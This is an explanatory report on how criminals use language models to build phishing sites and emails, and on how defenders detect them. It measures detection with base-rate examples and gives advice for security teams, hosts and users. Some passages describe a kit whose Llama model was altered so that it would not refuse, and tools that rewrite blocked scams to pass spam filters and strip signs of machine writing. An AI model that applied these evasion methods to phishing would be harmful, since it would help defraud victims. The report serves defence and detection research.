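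If criminals' use of LLMs multiplied over these two years, the models seem mostly to have replaced older ways of making phishing sites rather than increased the number of sites. The growth may also have happened in places APWG sees little of, such as search results. APWG warns that its data has a further gap because some email providers block users from forwarding phishing messages to it.

### AI-built sites in 2025 and 2026

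More recent counts mostly group sites by the tool that made them. Netcraft gives figures for two unnamed platforms. One, a service that builds sites from written prompts, received fewer than 250 abuse reports in January 2025 and more than 4,000 a month by October. For the other, attacks with AI-based tools rose over about a year from roughly 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026.

The 150-fold growth is less dramatic than it sounds because it started from only ten. These services were new and also gaining ordinary customers, so abuse could have risen steeply without becoming a larger share of the sites built on them. Luke Wood of Netcraft, who supplied the figures, says that recognising an AI-generated site is "not an exact science". The usual clue is the free subdomain that the builder assigns to each new site, and a criminal can remove that clue by buying a separate domain.

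Another security company, Proofpoint, has detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable addresses in email data every month since February 2025. This figure is hard to compare with Netcraft's 4,000, which counts reports instead of addresses in emails and covers an unnamed platform that may not be Lovable.

A malicious page on an AI platform may contain nothing made by AI. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that website generators made up about 40% of the AI services that criminals misused for phishing, and writing assistants about 30%. The phishing pages it examined on writing assistants had simple messages, such as an invitation to view a document, and no clear signs of AI involvement. The attackers were using the services as free hosting. The pages from website generators contained generated text and images, but Unit 42 considered the real attacks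 it had seen by mid-2025 "relatively rudimentary" and unlikely to fool most people.

### Phishing kits with AI built in

By 2026, criminals could also buy phishing kits that included a language model. Varonis, a data security company, tested the AI assistant in one of them, BlueKit. According to Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026), the default model was a version of Meta's Llama altered so that it would not refuse requests. The menu also listed commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the testers could not use them without further setup.

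The testers asked for a complete campaign against the head of security at an invented company, with an email, a QR code and a fake Microsoft login page. The assistant produced an outline full of placeholders that a criminal would have had to finish by hand. By April 2026, Varonis had not caught the kit in a live attack.

Varonis had seen BlueKit advertised with more than 40 website templates, and by September the kit covered 97 brands in 176 variants, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026). These numbers describe the seller's catalogue, not pages that anyone put online. The templates also work without the AI assistant, so even a count of live BlueKit pages would not show how many buyers used the assistant.

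*New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a count of live attacks for a second service, Athena StealthRoute. The email security company Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages connected with the service at around 2,280 organisations in the six months to 9 October 2026. The service's "AI Studio" takes orders for custom phishing text and supplies harmless-looking pages to show to security scanners while victims go to the real destination. Abnormal AI recognised the messages by the structure of their links, so the total includes any that customers wrote without the AI Studio.

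In device-code phishing, a victim enters a code on a genuine sign-in page and thereby logs in the attacker's device. The security company Huntress saw 1,380% more of it in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). Huntress links much of this to subscription services that include AI-powered workflows. But the attack doesn't need a fake sign-in page, so the figure is weak evidence of how many phishing pages LLMs write.

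Counts that rely on leftover chatbot text may soon miss even more pages. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against spam filters, has a chatbot rewrite any that fail, and removes patterns typical of machine writing. TheMailer works on emails, but the removal step would be easy to add to a program that publishes web pages. The number of pages with chatbot apologies could then fall because criminals had bought better software, even if they were publishing as many phishing pages as before.

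## Experiments and what they mean for detection and defence

In Securelist's 2024 article, Tushkanov calls searching for chatbot phrases an unreliable defence. He points out that the telltale words are easy to swap, that other models may use different phrases, and that machine-written text is especially hard to recognise in generic marketing copy. He recommends combining the text with metadata, page structure and machine learning. He gives no test results for this advice, but later experiments by other researchers bear on most of it.

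### What language models get wrong on a phishing page

*PhishGen* provides the most detailed evidence on page structure. In this experiment, 14 models generated phishing pages imitating Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo. Ji and colleagues compared these pages with 64 real phishing kits for the same brands, from a collection covering 2021 to 2025. Of the 28,121 generated pages that displayed properly, 10,889 captured and saved a made-up password.

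| | Pages by language models | Phishing kits |
|---|---|---|
| Worked from end to end | 38.7% | 57.8% |
| Showed the brand's name | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Showed a recognisable brand logo | 18.2% | 42.2% |
| Flagged by Phishpedia, a logo-based detector | 15.5% | 53.1% |

The kits' success rate is probably an underestimate. Ji and colleagues could not test 13 of the 64 kits because nobody had filled in where the stolen data should go. Of the other 51, 37 worked (73%). Only GPT 4.1 (90%) and Llama 4 (79%) had higher rates, and Gemini's was 71%.

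The most common fault in the generated pages was that they accepted a password but never saved it. This is a modest obstacle for a criminal who tests pages before using them, because 38.7% of the pages worked, or about one in every two or three.

The models tested are also weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the average may understate what criminals can get now. But a newer model doesn't always produce more working phishing pages. Only 34% of GPT 5's pages worked, far below the rate for the older GPT 4.1. It often produced a generic login page without the brand's name, or code that sent visitors to the real site without capturing anything.

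The pages did not look very convincing either. Ji and colleagues showed 61 people screenshots of generated pages beside the real ones and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The average was 2.02, and the best model, GPT 4.1, averaged 3.05. This was a strict test, since a victim rarely has the real page open for comparison. The participants did not rate the kits, so the study can't show whether people find kits more convincing. The ratings also matter little for lure pages like FreeDrain's, which display a screenshot of the real site.

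Kits reproduce logos more often because they include the brand's own image files, while a model usually has to redraw the logo in code. Phishpedia recognises a brand by its logo, so it misses most pages without one. The software that counted logos probably failed to recognise the Wells Fargo logo, so the logo percentages in the table are probably too low. It found that logo on none of the pages, including the 19 Wells Fargo kits, but Phishpedia flagged nine of those kits.

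The page code contained subtler traces. The models reproduced the structure of the real pages about as closely as the kits did, but usually left out the typography of the login form, such as the font and line spacing. Ji and colleagues suggest this happens because a company sets its fonts once for a whole site, while a model writes each page in isolation. Kit makers clone older pages, so their code is long and still contains styling instructions for particular browsers, which the models almost never produced.

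Ji and colleagues propose the missing typography as one signal among several. They compared the generated pages only with the real pages of four large companies, and a bakery's site built with an AI tool might lack the same typography. They also suggest looking for a brand's name next to a login or payment form, which is more directly tied to the fraud. A detector can then check whether the address belongs to that brand.

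### To-do lists and emojis in the code

Investigators also find traces of language models in the parts of a page's code that visitors never see. Netcraft's *Excessive Emojis as an AI Indicator ✨* describes emojis in code comments and in the messages a page writes to the browser's console, which developers use to find errors. Other signs are to-do lists, notes addressed to the person who requested the site, and comments that explain the obvious, such as one in a phishing site's code explaining how to use a menu button.

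Emojis can also point to an ordinary phishing kit. Many commercial kits use them in the messages that send stolen passwords to the criminal's Telegram channel, but seldom elsewhere. Netcraft therefore considers AI use probable only when emojis appear throughout the code and there are no signs of a kit, such as a credit to its original author. It also expects AI tools may use fewer emojis as they mature.

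Tidy, well-explained code is weaker evidence. The script that Hegel and colleagues found on a FreeDrain phishing page was neatly formatted and commented, but it contained the message "Successfull fetch data". A language model is unlikely to misspell "successful", so a person probably wrote or edited at least that line.

### Why signs of AI are not signs of fraud

Honest people also use language models to write web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of their AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or revised by a model. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include those of small businesses and local organisations.

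In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for whole sites made up mostly of machine-written prose. They found that 20.9% of English-language sites archived between January and July 2026, and with at least 15 suitable pages, fitted this description. They consider this figure a minimum because their detector misses text from the newest models.

In an example with invented figures, a security company scans 1,000,000 pages, of which 10,000 are phishing. If 24% of the other 990,000 contain AI text, a perfect AI-text detector would flag about 238,000 harmless pages. Even if a model had written every phishing page, only about 4% of the flagged pages would be phishing.

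A leftover chatbot phrase is a much narrower sign. Suppose it appears on 2% of phishing pages and 0.1% of the rest. It is then twenty times as common on phishing pages, but there are 99 times as many other pages, so most of the flagged pages are still harmless:

- 2% of 10,000 phishing pages = 200
- 0.1% of 990,000 other pages = 990
- 200 ÷ (200 + 990) ≈ 17%

A detector could also check for another sign, such as a login form under a brand's name at an address the brand does not own. Suppose this sign appears on 80% of phishing pages and 0.5% of other pages, whether or not they contain a chatbot phrase.

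| What the scanner looks for | Phishing pages flagged | Other pages flagged | Share that is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot phrase | 200 | 990 | 17% |
| Login form at the wrong address | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| Both | 160 | 5 | 97% |

Requiring both signs makes the flags very reliable but finds only 160 of the 10,000 phishing pages. The login form is the more useful of the two signs. A company could automatically block pages with both signs and look more closely at other pages with a suspicious form.

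The 97% also depends on the two signs being independent. Owners who leave chatbot phrases on honest pages may be careless in other ways, such as putting a partner's login form on their own site. If 10% of the honest pages with a chatbot phrase had such a form, instead of 0.5%, the scanner would flag 99 of them and the 97% would fall to 62%.

He and Govindan instead reduce errors by combining evidence from several pages of the same site. With one page per site, their system wrongly flagged up to 0.70% of human-written sites in most test runs and missed up to 15.2% of machine-written ones. With 15 pages, those figures fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. Combining pages is little help against a phishing site with only one page. The system also ignores pages with less than roughly a paragraph or two of prose, so it would skip a lure page with only a picture and a few lines of text.

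### How well detectors recognise the fraud itself

Most phishing detectors look for signs of fraud rather than signs of AI, but rewording a message can still mislead them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on human-written and LLM-written messages. The study covered the text of messages, mostly emails, and excluded web pages, so its results apply only to Kaspersky's advice about text.

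Nine of the ten detectors did worse on the LLM-written messages than on the human-written ones. The researchers scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for results no better than chance. The score of SecureNet, the best detector on human-written messages, fell from 0.779 to 0.528. Only Email Agent scored higher, rising from 0.217 to 0.275. Chen and colleagues note that the human-written and LLM-written messages came from different datasets, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

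Another of their tests avoids that problem. They tested detectors on the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten by three methods, and the results changed significantly from one method to another. The scam in each message stayed the same, so the wording must have caused the difference.

SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing messages written by a DeepSeek model, while the XGBoost detector caught 87.8%. Both detectors had a correlation of about 0.20 on that test, so XGBoost was hardly better overall and must have flagged many legitimate messages as well.

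Chen and colleagues also examined messages that SecureNet caught but the best industrial detector missed. These had less urgent wording and fewer requests to log in or submit information than the messages both detectors caught. This supports Tushkanov's point about phrase lists, because a rewrite can remove the expected words and leave the scam intact.

Language models can also detect phishing sites. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), Ji and Kim, two members of the *PhishGen* team, gave several models the address, screenshot and code of 19,131 phishing sites from 2024. GPT 4.1 recognised 93.9% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash 90.5%. Phishpedia recognised 35%, or 43% after the researchers added more brands to its reference list.

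The false-alarm rates are much less certain, because Ji and Kim tested only 243 legitimate sites. GPT 4.1 wrongly flagged seven of them (2.9%) and was unsure about another 54 (22%). Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.8%. Gemini wrongly flagged 15 (6.2%). The legitimate sites also belonged to brands that phishers imitate, so the rate for ordinary small sites could differ.

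In the invented example, GPT 4.1 would find about 9,400 of the 10,000 phishing pages but also flag about 28,500 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. It would give no definite answer on another 220,000 harmless pages. It also took more than five seconds per page, about four times as long as Phishpedia. Running quick checks on every page and giving the model only the suspicious ones would make more sense.

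Screening pages with a simple check for login forms at the wrong address before GPT 4.1 sees them would help less than the separate error rates suggest. All seven of the model's false alarms involved a site that asked for data and had an address the model flagged as suspicious. The check would probably send the model the same kind of legitimate page that it misclassifies.

Models may still be useful for pages without a logo, because they can read the brand's name. Gemini identified the imitated brand from a screenshot 94% of the time, compared with 72% from the page's code and 29% from its address. But about 89% of the phishing sites in this test had a logo, so the result is weak evidence of how well Gemini would do on the logo-free pages that models tend to produce.

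### Measures for security teams

Before it searches for a brand's name, a filter should undo disguises such as FreeDrain's 46 renderings of "Trezor". It can use a table to replace look-alike letters, and it can delete the invisible zero-width spaces that FreeDrain's operators also used. It should also record any disguise it finds as a useful second sign of phishing, because a company has little reason to write its own name in mixed alphabets. Replacing letters won't fix misspellings such as "trezsor", which appeared in one FreeDrain address, so the filter also needs to look for near matches.

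Defenders are likely to find more by following the links than by reading the text, because the redirectors change less than the lures do. Hegel and colleagues list about 70 redirector domains and more than 38,000 subdomains with lure pages, so blocking one redirector could disable many lures. The same long identifier also appears after two different redirector domain names on the list, so a team that searches for it might recognise a new redirector after the operators abandon an old one.

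Teams need to revisit suspicious pages on a schedule, from different networks and browsers, because a lure like FreeDrain's can look harmless at first. They should also check what else uses a redirector before blocking it, because FreeDrain may have shared its redirectors with others.

### Measures for hosting platforms

Hosts can see, for example, who opened an account and when a page changed, which outsiders can't. Hegel and colleagues found that most of the free platforms FreeDrain used had no way to report a page from the page itself, so they had to search each company's policies and support forms. They recommend a report button on every published page and a direct contact for security researchers. They also want hosts to watch for bulk sign-ups, similar site names and templates repeated across many accounts.

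Checks at sign-up are often weak. Unit 42 found a popular AI website builder that let people publish without verifying an email address or phone number. According to Netcraft, several builders block well-known throwaway inboxes, but most accept free webmail accounts. An email check alone would not have stopped FreeDrain, which had a separate address for every GitHub account, but the addresses were named in similar ways, which might have exposed it.

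A scan at first publication would also miss a lure that becomes malicious later. Hosts could catch the switch by rescanning a page whenever its owner changes an outgoing link.

Fast removal limits the damage from phishing pages that aren't blocked. Netcraft gives its median takedown time as 33 minutes. Thieves can empty a wallet in less time than that, so a takedown protects later visitors rather than the first victims.

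### Advice for users

Netcraft noted in 2024 that good writing was no longer much evidence that a site is genuine. By 2026, page design was not much better evidence. The journalist McCarty Carino (2026) searched Google for the hair care brand Davines and clicked a sponsored result for its supposed official shop. The site had no spelling mistakes or clumsy graphics and looked much like the real one on a phone. Just before paying, McCarty Carino noticed that the address was davineas.com.

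Users should therefore check that the address is on the company's own domain before they enter a password or card number. An address ending in a familiar host's domain, such as gitbook.io or webflow.io, shows only where someone published the page.

Netcraft also advises people to ask how they reached a site and whether a message pressed them to hurry. That helps with phishing emails, but FreeDrain reached its victims through search results. For accounts that hold money, using a saved bookmark or typing the known address is safer than searching for the site. A request for a seed phrase on a page found through a search engine is a much stronger warning sign than anything in the page's prose.
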